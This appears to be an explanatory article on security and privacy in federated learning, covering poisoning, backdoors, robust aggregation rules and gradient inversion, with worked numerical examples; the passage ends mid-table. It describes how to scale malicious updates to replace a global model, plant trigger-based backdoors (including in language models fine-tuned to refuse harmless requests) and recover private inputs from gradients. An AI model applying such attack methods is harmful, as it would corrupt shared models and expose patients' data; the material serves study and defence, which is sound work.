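# Defending federated learning against poisoning, model inversion and free-riding with client attestation and trusted execution environments

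## What is federated learning, and whom does each participant have to trust?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. A machine-learning model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. In federated learning, each participant, or client, receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own examples and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all the clients. Ordinarily, a developer gathers all the examples in one data centre and trains the model there.

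The name "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016). They wanted to train on the photographs and typed text on people's phones without collecting either. Medicine has a similar problem. The total number of patients may be large, but their records are scattered across health systems that cannot easily pool them, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*.

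A developer who holds all the data can inspect them and knows what code ran on them. Federated learning keeps the data apart, so nobody is in that position. The server's operator cannot look at the clients' data or machines, and the clients cannot look inside the server.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

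1. The server selects some of the clients that are available. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and so produces a model update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, often without waiting for the slowest clients.
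5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from there.

Training a model for phones typically takes one to ten days and 500 to 10,000 such rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round.

The best-known rule for combining the updates is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced along with the name. Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and repeats the step

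$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

for one small batch $b$ of its data after another. Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The client ends up with a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes the average, weighted by the amount of data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

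Suppose the model has a single parameter, $w$, which estimates the mean of some measurement. Each client's error is half the squared distance between $w$ and the mean of its own data, so the gradient is $w$ minus that mean. The global model starts at 4, $\eta$ is 0.5, and each of three clients takes one step on all its data.

| Client | Examples | Mean of its data | Gradient at 4 | Local model | Weight |
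|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| B | 300 | 6 | −2 | 5 | 0.3 |
| C | 600 | 10 | −6 | 7 | 0.6 |

The new global model is 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6. The server gets the same answer if the clients send only their changes (−1, +1 and +3), since their weighted sum is 2, and 4 + 2 = 6. Two more rounds bring the model to 7 and then 7.5, approaching 8, the true mean of all 1,000 examples. Every example stays on its client throughout.

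The server has trusted the clients for a lot here, including the example counts they report. If A had reported 5,100 examples instead of 100, the weights would have become 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. The new model would have been 3.5, which is further from the right answer than the starting model, even though every client trained correctly.

In practice, each client takes many training steps before it sends an update to the server. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with sending a gradient after every step. Taking many steps also makes an update hard to check. The update is the result of a long computation on data the server does not have, so the server's operator cannot simply repeat the work.

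### Phones and hospitals

There are two main kinds of federation, and the difference matters for almost every defence. In a cross-device federation, the clients are consumer devices; the standard example is Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals building a diagnostic model or banks looking for fraud. The technical contrasts below come from Avent and colleagues.

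| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
| Participation | Usually once per task, if at all; 5% or more drop out of a round | Potentially every round; almost always available |
| Identity | The server does not address clients individually | The server knows each client by name |
| Agreement | A setting that the user can switch off | Contracts and institutional approvals |
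| Who controls the machine | The phone's owner, or whoever has broken into it | The organisation's own staff |

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on federations of US national laboratories and of health institutions, reports that agreements and approvals frequently hold up projects in regulated fields. But a contract also gives the other members some recourse if a hospital cheats, because its name and signature are on file, which is not true of one phone among a billion. Phones are also harder to protect from outsiders because, as the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) notes, their owners generally lack the expertise and resources that an organisation can put into security.

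Suppose a federation of ten hospitals wants to train an image classifier that sorts chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. Together the hospitals hold 100,000 images, which their own radiologists have labelled. The largest hospital has 30,000 and the smallest 2,000, so federated averaging gives their updates weights of 0.30 and 0.02. Each hospital trains on its own computers, and all ten take part in every round. A technology company runs the server in a commercial cloud. If the largest hospital goes through its images once per round in batches of 50, its update results from 600 gradient steps on images that nobody outside the hospital may see.

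These hospitals are invented, but real ones use the same arrangement. In January 2026, Taiwan's health ministry started a platform that links 16 hospitals, keeps their records on site and combines the parameters on a ministry server, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網, in *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台 強化智慧醫療效能*. In Germany, Apheris and T-Systems offer a version that combines the parameters in a cloud, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026). The same announcement cites a feasibility study on outlining multiple sclerosis lesions that used 512 MRI cases from three institutions, so real medical federations can be much smaller than the invented one.

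### Honest clients that disagree

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is a separate draw from the same source. Data in a federation are almost always non-IID, because one client's examples differ in kind from another's. Among the ten hospitals, a specialist lung centre will have a higher share of pneumonia cases than a small general hospital. Two hospitals with different X-ray machines will have different-looking images of the same disease, and two groups of radiologists may label the same borderline image differently. Avent and colleagues treat these as distinct problems, and differing labels are the most awkward for a shared model because no single answer is right for both hospitals.

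The differences between clients' data are also much of the reason to federate. Kotevska and colleagues describe a language model that four US supercomputing sites fine-tuned together on chemistry tasks, with a different group of tasks at each site. Over eight rounds, the global model's test loss (its average error on held-out examples) fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it consistently beat the model that any one site trained alone. But these differences also make dishonest clients harder to catch, because the obvious way to find one is to look for an update unlike the others, and the lung centre's honest update would also stand out. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* and concluded that non-IID data make poisoning easier and weaken the usual defences.

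### Hiding one client's contribution

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. One common construction uses random masks that cancel when the updates are added. In the three-client example, the weighted updates were −0.1, 0.3 and 1.8. Suppose each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, say 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 7 for B and C. In each pair, the first client adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it. A sends 69.9, B sends −42.7 and C sends −25.2. None of these figures is useful alone, but they add up to 2.0, the sum the server needs. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a masked value looks completely random, and they must handle clients that drop out partway through. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google runs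 secure aggregation in production for models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round. The obvious drawback is that the server cannot examine individual updates for signs of tampering.

The sum can still give something away, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy limits how much. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible results,

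$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

This means that including one person's data can make a result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small term $\delta$. In federated training, the usual method is to cap the size of each client's update and then add random noise to the sum. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which usually makes the model worse.

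In practice, $\varepsilon$ varies widely. Daly and colleagues report values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models, with $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$. The lowest value allows a factor of about 2.7 and the highest a factor of roughly 880,000, which is almost no worst-case guarantee, although actual leakage may be far below the bound.

The guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. The server added it for those Gboard models, so the guarantee holds only if the server really does so. Clients can add noise themselves, but if each adds enough to protect itself, the total overwhelms the signal. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, rates that option as currently impractical for protecting whole users in cross-device training. As a compromise, each client can add a little noise while secure aggregation hides everything except the noisy sum. Hospitals must also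 choose whether to hide each hospital's participation or each patient's. Noise large enough to hide one hospital among ten would ruin the classifier, so protecting individual patients is the realistic choice.

### Who can harm whom

Any of the ten client hospitals, or an intruder on its network, can poison the model by corrupting the hospital's training data or sending an update that did not come from honest training. This harms the other nine hospitals and, ultimately, their patients.

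The server's operator can harm the clients, because updates carry traces of the data behind them and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from them. In a footnote to the founding paper, McMahan and colleagues note that the gradient of a simple model based on word counts can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Avent and colleagues state that basic federated learning offers no formal guarantee of privacy. The contrary belief persists, and even Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in their background section that updates do not reflect personal information, though they later catalogue attacks that prove otherwise.

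Other clients can also try to learn about a hospital's data. Each hospital sees the global model before and after every round. If it knows its aggregation weight, it can subtract its own contribution and obtain the combined update of the other nine. In a federation of two, that would be the other hospital's exact update. Outsiders can probe the finished model if they get access to it, but many cross-silo federations release it only to members, so the other members are the more pressing concern.

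A client can also free-ride by collecting the global model each round and returning an update that took it no work to produce. Avent and colleagues raise this problem mainly for cross-silo federations, where the members may be business competitors and each may suspect that its data are improving a rival's product.

How much damage the server can do depends on what its operator is able and willing to change. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol exactly, but its operator may keep and analyse every message. Daly and colleagues describe this as a model of an attacker who can read what is on the server but cannot deploy new code there. The operator of a malicious server can also change what the server does, for example by sending one hospital an altered model designed to draw out more information, or by leaving out the noise that differential privacy requires. Secure aggregation may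 not help, because the operator can fill a round with fake clients whose updates it already knows, then subtract those updates from the sum to recover the one real update that remains. Daly and colleagues call scalable protection against this attack an open problem.

So a privacy guarantee against an honest-but-curious server may be worth little to a hospital that doubts the company running it, because the hospital has no ordinary way to find out whether the server is honest. Phone owners had the same problem for years. With the older Gboard system, they could inspect the program on their own device with substantial effort, but they could not check what ran on Google's side, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Google has since changed the design so that phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments,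 which are hardware-isolated areas on the server that can prove to a distant party what code they have loaded. The company in the hospital example, in turn, cannot see what code the ten hospitals run.

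## How do malicious clients poison the shared model?

Someone who controls a client can poison the shared model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data but runs the training code as intended. In the federation of ten hospitals, for example, an attacker might relabel one hospital's pneumonia X-rays as healthy and then train on them normally. In model poisoning, the attacker sends an update that the agreed training code did not produce. They might skip the training and upload any list of numbers of the right length.

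Hardware-based defences can check that a client ran the agreed code. This check would catch model poisoning, in which the client submits made-up numbers instead of the code's output, but it would miss data poisoning, in which the client runs the agreed code on tampered data such as relabelled X-rays.

Data poisoning usually does less damage per client than model poisoning, because the training program limits what bad data can do to an update. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) give the example of max(*x*, *y*), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training example can produce a slope of 50 there, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update. But data poisoning needs much less access, since the attacker only has to change some data, not break into the software.

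Some attacks are close to the boundary between data poisoning and model poisoning. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) leave every example and label intact but change which examples the client's program draws, favouring those hardest for the model. They call this data poisoning, but it counts as model poisoning under the definitions used here because it alters the training code.

Attackers also differ in what they want:

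- An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A common method is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the labels according to a fixed rule. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 0 becomes 9, class 1 becomes 8, and so on.
- A targeted attack causes errors on particular inputs or classes, such as one kind of pneumonia.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs with a trigger chosen by the attacker. A hospital could stamp a small white square on some of its pneumonia X-rays, label them healthy and mix them with its normal images. The finished model would then tend to call any X-ray with the square healthy.

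A backdoored model can score well on ordinary test images, so such testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Mild untargeted attacks can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

### Why plain averaging is exposed

Suppose that $n$ clients have equal weight, and that one of them adds $nd$ to its honest update. If $u_k$ is the honest update of client $k$ and $\bar u$ is the honest average, the server computes

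$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_k u_k + nd\right) = \bar u + d$$

To shift the mean of $n$ updates by $d$, one client must add $nd$ to its honest update. With 100 clients, a shift of 1 requires adding 100. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so a single client can move the global model anywhere. When the weights differ, the client multiplies the desired shift by one divided by its weight. The smallest hospital in the example has a weight of 0.02 and would have to multiply by 50, while the largest, at 0.30, would multiply by only 3.3.

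The same arithmetic lets an attacker replace the global model. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes a version in which the attacker trains a backdoored model, then multiplies the difference between that model and the current global model by roughly $n$. Honest updates are small late in training, so the average is close to the attacker's model. A client seldom knows $n$, but it can estimate the factor by trial.

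An obvious remedy is to limit the size of each update, usually measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values). With 100 clients and a norm limit of 5, one attacker can shift the model by at most 5/100 = 0.05 a round. Twenty attackers pushing in the same direction could shift it by 1. In a federation of ten equally weighted hospitals, a single attacker could shift it by 0.5, because there are fewer honest updates to dilute the bad one.

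The limit applies to each round separately. With 100 clients, an attacker who takes part in all 500 rounds could in principle shift the model by 25 in total, although honest clients' updates will counteract the shift once the model starts to fit their data badly.

### Four ways to limit a bad update

Robust aggregation means combining client updates with a rule that limits the effect of outlying or malicious ones. The simplest such rule is norm bounding. The server scales down any update whose norm exceeds a set limit so that it meets the limit, then averages the updates as usual.

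Trimmed mean works on one parameter at a time. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter, discards the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest, and averages the rest, where $m$ is the number of attackers the server's operator wants to withstand.

Krum compares whole updates. For each one, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. It then adopts only the update with the lowest total. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several updates with the lowest totals.

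FLTrust requires the server to have a small, clean dataset of its own. The server trains on it to get a reference update $u_0$, and then gives each client's update $u_i$ a trust score based on the angle $\theta_i$ between the two:

$$S_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i), \qquad \text{combined update} = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i$$

An update that points away from the reference gets a score of zero. The fraction in the middle rescales every update to the length of the reference, so a client gains nothing by sending a very long update.

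A model with one parameter and five equally weighted clients can illustrate the rules. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1, and an attacker sends −20. The norm limit is 2, and trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values. Krum is configured for one attacker, and the server's reference update for FLTrust is 0.9.

| Rule | What happens to the −20 | Combined update |
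|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | It counts in full | −3.12 |
| Norm bounding | It shrinks to −2 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | It drops out, and so does the 1.5 | 0.97 |
| Krum | It has the highest total distance; the 1.0 has the lowest | 1.0 |
| FLTrust | It points the wrong way and gets a score of zero | 0.9 |

FLTrust returns exactly the server's update here because a single parameter can only go up or down. With millions of parameters, the honest updates point in slightly different directions, and each contributes to the result.

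All four rules are hard to use with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates from the server. Clients could limit the norm of their own updates before masking them, but a model poisoner would skip that step.

### When an honest update looks malicious

If the specialist lung centre takes the attacker's place and its unusual patients produce an update of −3, all five clients are honest and the correct average is 0.28. Norm bounding gives 0.48, trimmed mean 0.97, Krum 1.0 and FLTrust 0.9, exactly as they did with the attacker. The server sees only the updates, so it may be unable to tell an unusual hospital from a dishonest one.

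When clients hold non-IID data, robust aggregation can lower accuracy even if nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with the images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, norm bounding and trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%. It keeps one client's update per round, so it discards what the other clients learned.

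Harmful updates are also harder to detect when clients' data vary. One attack in the benchmark, MinMax, sends a harmful update that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so it can stray further when the honest updates are widely scattered. Zhang and colleagues tested MinMax on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and averaged the results over the defences. In the runs closest to federated averaging, the attack lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 91.4% with IID data and from 91.4% to 35.2% with non-IID data. The effect of non-IID data depends heavily on the task, however. On CIFAR-10, switching from IID to non-IID data lowered accuracy under attack only from 73.9% to 71.7%.

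Attackers can imitate honest updates to language models too. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reduced accuracy by up to 26% with two malicious clients out of seven. The malicious updates resembled the honest ones in both distance and direction.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

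Up to 2021, research on untargeted poisoning commonly assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who included researchers at Google, argued that this was unrealistic for phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million devices. Devices cost roughly $25 each to buy, and the attacker must also break into them, avoid anti-malware services and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone capable of all this could use the same access to commit bank fraud or steal logins.

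They estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires compromising the client more deeply. These limits are judgements based on surveys and discussions among practitioners, not measured attack rates. The limits also depend on the provider keeping out fake clients, which would otherwise be a much easier way to reach a high percentage.

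Selecting clients at random also helps the defender. One test used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, with 34,000 clients, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of the clients are malicious, there are three or four attackers, and the server picks one of them in only about one round in 200.

According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced FEMNIST accuracy under plain averaging from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it to 73.4%. Its results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, from a baseline of 82.3%, so the paper is inconsistent about which attack did more harm. Both sets of figures contradict the earlier belief that a single malicious client stops plain averaging from learning anything.

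Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. One enormous update can ruin an unprotected model at once, but a run that had already reached 73% would still score 73%. The plain-averaging figures are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the final model would be.

The results for robust rules are more convincing. With 1% of clients malicious, ten times the ceiling for data poisoning, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding protected the model as well as Multi-Krum and trimmed mean did, with much less computation. With 5,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while norm bounding computes only 5,000 norms. In a longer test, with 0.1% of clients poisoning the model for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5% under norm bounding and was unaffected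 under the other two rules. This fits the arithmetic above, since a norm limit slows an attacker down but doesn't stop the attack.

They also found that capping the size of each client's dataset works well against untargeted data poisoning. Their strongest data poisoners each trained on 20,000 falsely labelled FEMNIST examples, while an average client had about 20. When poisoners had at most 100 times as many examples as the average client, the damage was negligible, even if the server simply averaged all the clients' updates.

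For hospitals and banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely more on argument than on experiment. They consider sustained model poisoning impractical there because the members have contracts, professionally maintained systems and a risk of criminal liability. They did test data poisoning, but only with attackers who were a small share of the people whose data the organisations held. It had no effect, whether the bad data sat in a few organisations or were spread across all of them. The test did not cover a hospital whose own staff, or an intruder, corrupts its whole dataset. In a federation of ten, one such hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round.

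### A harsher test

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting. Every client took part in every round. In the runs closest to federated averaging, 4 of the 20 clients were malicious. The MNIST averages below cover both IID and non-IID data. The last column combines label flipping with backdoor attacks, some of which also manipulate the update.

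| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success rate of backdoors and label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Norm bounding again did better against model poisoning than two more elaborate rules, even with far more attackers than Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic. But it was almost useless against backdoors and label flipping. Backdoors probably get through because they do not require a large update. A client that trains normally on a mixture of clean and triggered images can stay within the limit and add a little of the backdoor each round.

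Krum blocked most of the backdoors but did worse than plain averaging under model poisoning. When Krum picks a malicious update, that update becomes the entire result for the round, and some attackers design their updates to be picked. Its protection against backdoors also weakened with non-IID data. In the runs closest to federated averaging, the backdoor success rate rose from 20.0% to 45.8%.

FLTrust has the best figures in the table, but its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which many federations lack. The technology company that runs the hospitals' server, for example, has no patients, so it would have to get labelled X-rays from another source. FLTrust also did not lead on every task. On CIFAR-10, 46.3% of the backdoor and label-flipping attacks succeeded against it, compared with 9.0% against Krum.

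### Backdoors in language models

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in federated fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further for a particular use. They tested three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. All ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious. Each malicious client poisoned half of its training examples with a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", and the response the attacker wanted the model to give whenever the trigger appeared.

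In one test, attackers tried to make a Llama model refuse harmless requests. With plain averaging, the model refused 40% to 91% of requests containing a trigger, depending on the type of trigger, and at most about 1% of those without one. FLAME is a defence that filters updates by direction, shrinks long ones and adds noise. It barely changed these rates, although it had been among the best defences in the image benchmark. In a related test on the same model, FLAME caught only 16% of the malicious updates and rejected about half of the honest ones.

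Chen and colleagues explain this by the way the updates cluster. Honest clients have different data and send scattered updates, while attackers who share a goal send similar ones. A filter that removes stragglers will then remove many honest clients. Their own method, FedGraph, looks at the pattern of similarities instead:

1. The server links two clients if the cosine of the angle between their updates is above 0.8.
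2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network.
3. It looks for a group of more than half the clients with similar descriptions, and gives the outliers a weight of zero.

Four attackers linked only to each other will have different descriptions from the honest majority, whether the honest clients are all linked together or not at all. In the test where FLAME did so badly, FedGraph caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and wrongly rejected 2.3% of the honest ones. Most of the backdoors then failed almost completely. The abstract reports success rates below 10% throughout, but in the detailed results for sentiment classification, 29% to 50% of the inputs with a trigger still got the attacker's answer. About as many inputs without a trigger also got that answer, so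 much of this may be ordinary error.

A lone attacker is harder for FedGraph to find, because there is no group to detect. With one malicious client in ten, it caught only 30% to 40% of the malicious updates. But the backdoors were also much weaker, with an average success rate of about 10% under plain averaging. Three of the five trigger types had a success rate of zero, and the highest rate was 37%.

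The models' poor quality is another reason for caution. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and in the paper's comparison the model trained with plain averaging had a perplexity above 250,000, which is worse than picking each next word at random from its vocabulary. A backdoor is dangerous because the model otherwise seems normal, and probably nobody would deploy a model that performs this badly. Adding enough noise for differential privacy stopped every backdoor that Chen and colleagues tried it on, but it also turned the model's output into nonsense.

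### Why the results disagree

The three sets of experiments differ in almost every setting that matters. The middle column describes the runs closest to federated averaging.

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 1,000 to 34,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Clients in each round | 25 to 50 | All | All |
| Malicious share | Realistic ceiling of 0.01% to 0.1%; tests up to 10% | 20% | Up to 40% |
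| Attackers' aim | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy, targeted errors or backdoors | Backdoors |

The number of attackers in a typical round probably explains most of the disagreement over untargeted attacks. With equal weights, attackers can shift the model in an average round by at most the norm limit times their share of the clients. For a limit of 5, that is 0.0005 when 0.01% of clients are malicious and 1 when 20% are, a 2,000-fold difference. The model also has time to recover when attackers are rare. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which participants take turns training one model, and bases a defence on the tendency of backdoors to fade under later honest updates.

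Differences in the attackers' aims explain most of the remaining disagreement. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only untargeted attacks, and they acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their finding that norm bounding is enough is therefore consistent with the later benchmark, where norm bounding failed against backdoors.

For a keyboard with a billion users, norm bounding and a cap on dataset size seem adequate against untargeted damage if the operator can keep fake clients out, though backdoors remain a concern. The ten hospitals are harder to protect, because even one malicious hospital makes up 10% of the clients in every round. Stricter filtering would help against some attackers, but it could also exclude the lung centre, whose unusual patients are one of the best reasons to include it.

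## What private data can be reconstructed from model updates?

What an attacker can learn about the ten hospitals' patients from the shared model and the updates ranges from a yes-or-no answer about one patient to an exact copy of a record, depending on the attack:

- Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, but the answer can still be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on heart-failure patients, anyone who learns that it used a patient's record also learns the diagnosis.
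- Model inversion, in the strict sense, means inferring training data from a trained model. The result is often a typical input instead of a real one. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, describe versions that use the global model to steer an image generator towards pictures resembling other clients' data.
- Gradient inversion means reconstructing particular training examples from a client's model update. It can be more precise, because an update reflects one client's data in one round, while a finished model blends everyone's.

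Writers on federated learning often call gradient inversion "model inversion" too, so it is worth checking which attack a risk assessment has in mind.

### An exact leak from a single example

The simplest leak needs only division. In a linear layer of a neural network, each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs $x$ by a list of weights $w$, adds up the results and adds one more parameter, the bias $b$. Its output is $z = w \cdot x + b$. Write $L$ for the model's error on a training example and $\delta$ for the rate at which $L$ changes with $z$. The chain rule of calculus then gives the two gradients that the client sends:

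$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns $x$, the private input, unless $\delta$ is zero.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5), the weights are (1, 1), the bias is 0.1 and the correct output is 0. The neuron's output is 0.8. If the error is half the squared difference from the correct output, $\delta$ is also 0.8. The client sends a weight gradient of (0.16, 0.40) and a bias gradient of 0.8. The server's operator divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the input, (0.2, 0.5), without knowing the correct output. This also works if the client sends the parameter changes after one training step, because the step size multiplies both gradients and cancels.

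With two examples in the batch, the division gives only a mixture. Add a second example, (0.7, 0.4), whose correct output is 1. The neuron's output for it is 1.2, so its $\delta$ is 0.2. The client averages the gradients over the batch and sends (0.15, 0.24) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing gives (0.30, 0.48), which is neither example. It is 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. In general, for a batch of $n$ examples,

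$$\frac{\partial L / \partial w}{\partial L / \partial b} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sum_k \delta_k}$$

Many other pairs of examples would produce the same mixture, so the attacker needs more information. Some of it comes from the other neurons, each of which gives a different mixture. However, many networks use neurons that output zero whenever $z$ is negative, and an example that leaves such a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates such a neuron, the division returns that example exactly, however large the batch is.

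### Guessing the data and checking the gradient

A more general attack, called gradient matching, works by trial and error. The attacker makes up a batch of data, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the data until this gradient matches the one the client sent. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the goal as

$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\; \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta L(x^*, y^*),\ \nabla_\theta L(x, y)\big) + \lambda\,\omega(x)$$

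Here $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the client's real inputs and labels. The attacker can't see them but does have their gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(x^*, y^*)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The attacker's current guess is $x$ and $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the guess's gradient is from the real one, for example by the squared distance or the angle between them. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises implausible guesses. For images, $\omega$ often adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures over random speckle.

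In the single-example case above, a guess of (0.5, 0.5) produces gradients of 0.55, 0.55 and 1.1. Their squared distance from the real gradients of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.8 is 0.26. A better guess of (0.3, 0.5) reduces it to 0.02, and the true input to zero. Attackers usually work out the labels first, because adjusting inputs and labels together is difficult. They then start their guess at the input from random noise.

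Guo and colleagues found that reconstructions get worse when batches are larger, images have higher resolution, a batch contains several examples of the same class, or the model is already well trained. They also proved a bound on the error that grows with the square root of the batch size and the number of pixels. But the bound covers the total error across the batch, which would grow at that rate even if the error per pixel stayed the same, so their experiments are better evidence.

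Taking many local steps before sending an update also protects the client. The largest hospital's update results from 600 steps, so it is very different from one gradient on one image. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary federated averaging already resists gradient matching to some extent, and recommend larger batches and more local steps as defences.

### Modern image models are hard to invert

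Early demonstrations of gradient matching often used small images, simple networks or tiny batches. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether it works on image models closer to those in real use. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and made its task easy. The server knew the labels, the client took a single training step, and in most tests the batch was one image, chosen because it was vulnerable.

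They also strengthened the attack, so that its failure would be more informative. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales values using their mean and variance. During training, a client computes these from its current batch and mixes them into a running average, typically with a weight of 10%. If the server sends out a running mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch's own mean must be 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5. Earlier attacks had used the running mean, 2.3. Using the batch's exact mean raised the similarity between the reconstructed and real images from 0.030 to 0.054, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both scores are very low, even though this was one of the successful attacks, so the researchers also judged the results by eye.

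A failed attack might mean that the gradient lacks the necessary information, or only that the search got stuck. To help tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues designed a probe that uses the real image $x^*$ and random noise $x_0$. It follows the straight path between them,

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

and at points along the way it compares a small step towards the real image with ten random steps of the same length. The non-specificity rate, $\nu$, is the share of comparisons in which the best random step improves the gradient match more. A rate near 0 means that the gradient points clearly towards the image. Near 1, an attacker starting from noise has nothing to follow. The probe takes about a tenth of the computation of one full attack.

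The tests covered image classifiers and object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph. The ImageNet photographs were 224 × 224 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 images were 32 × 32.

| Model | Setting | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, one image | Faint traces of overall colour |
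| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T | ImageNet, one image | Almost entirely noise |
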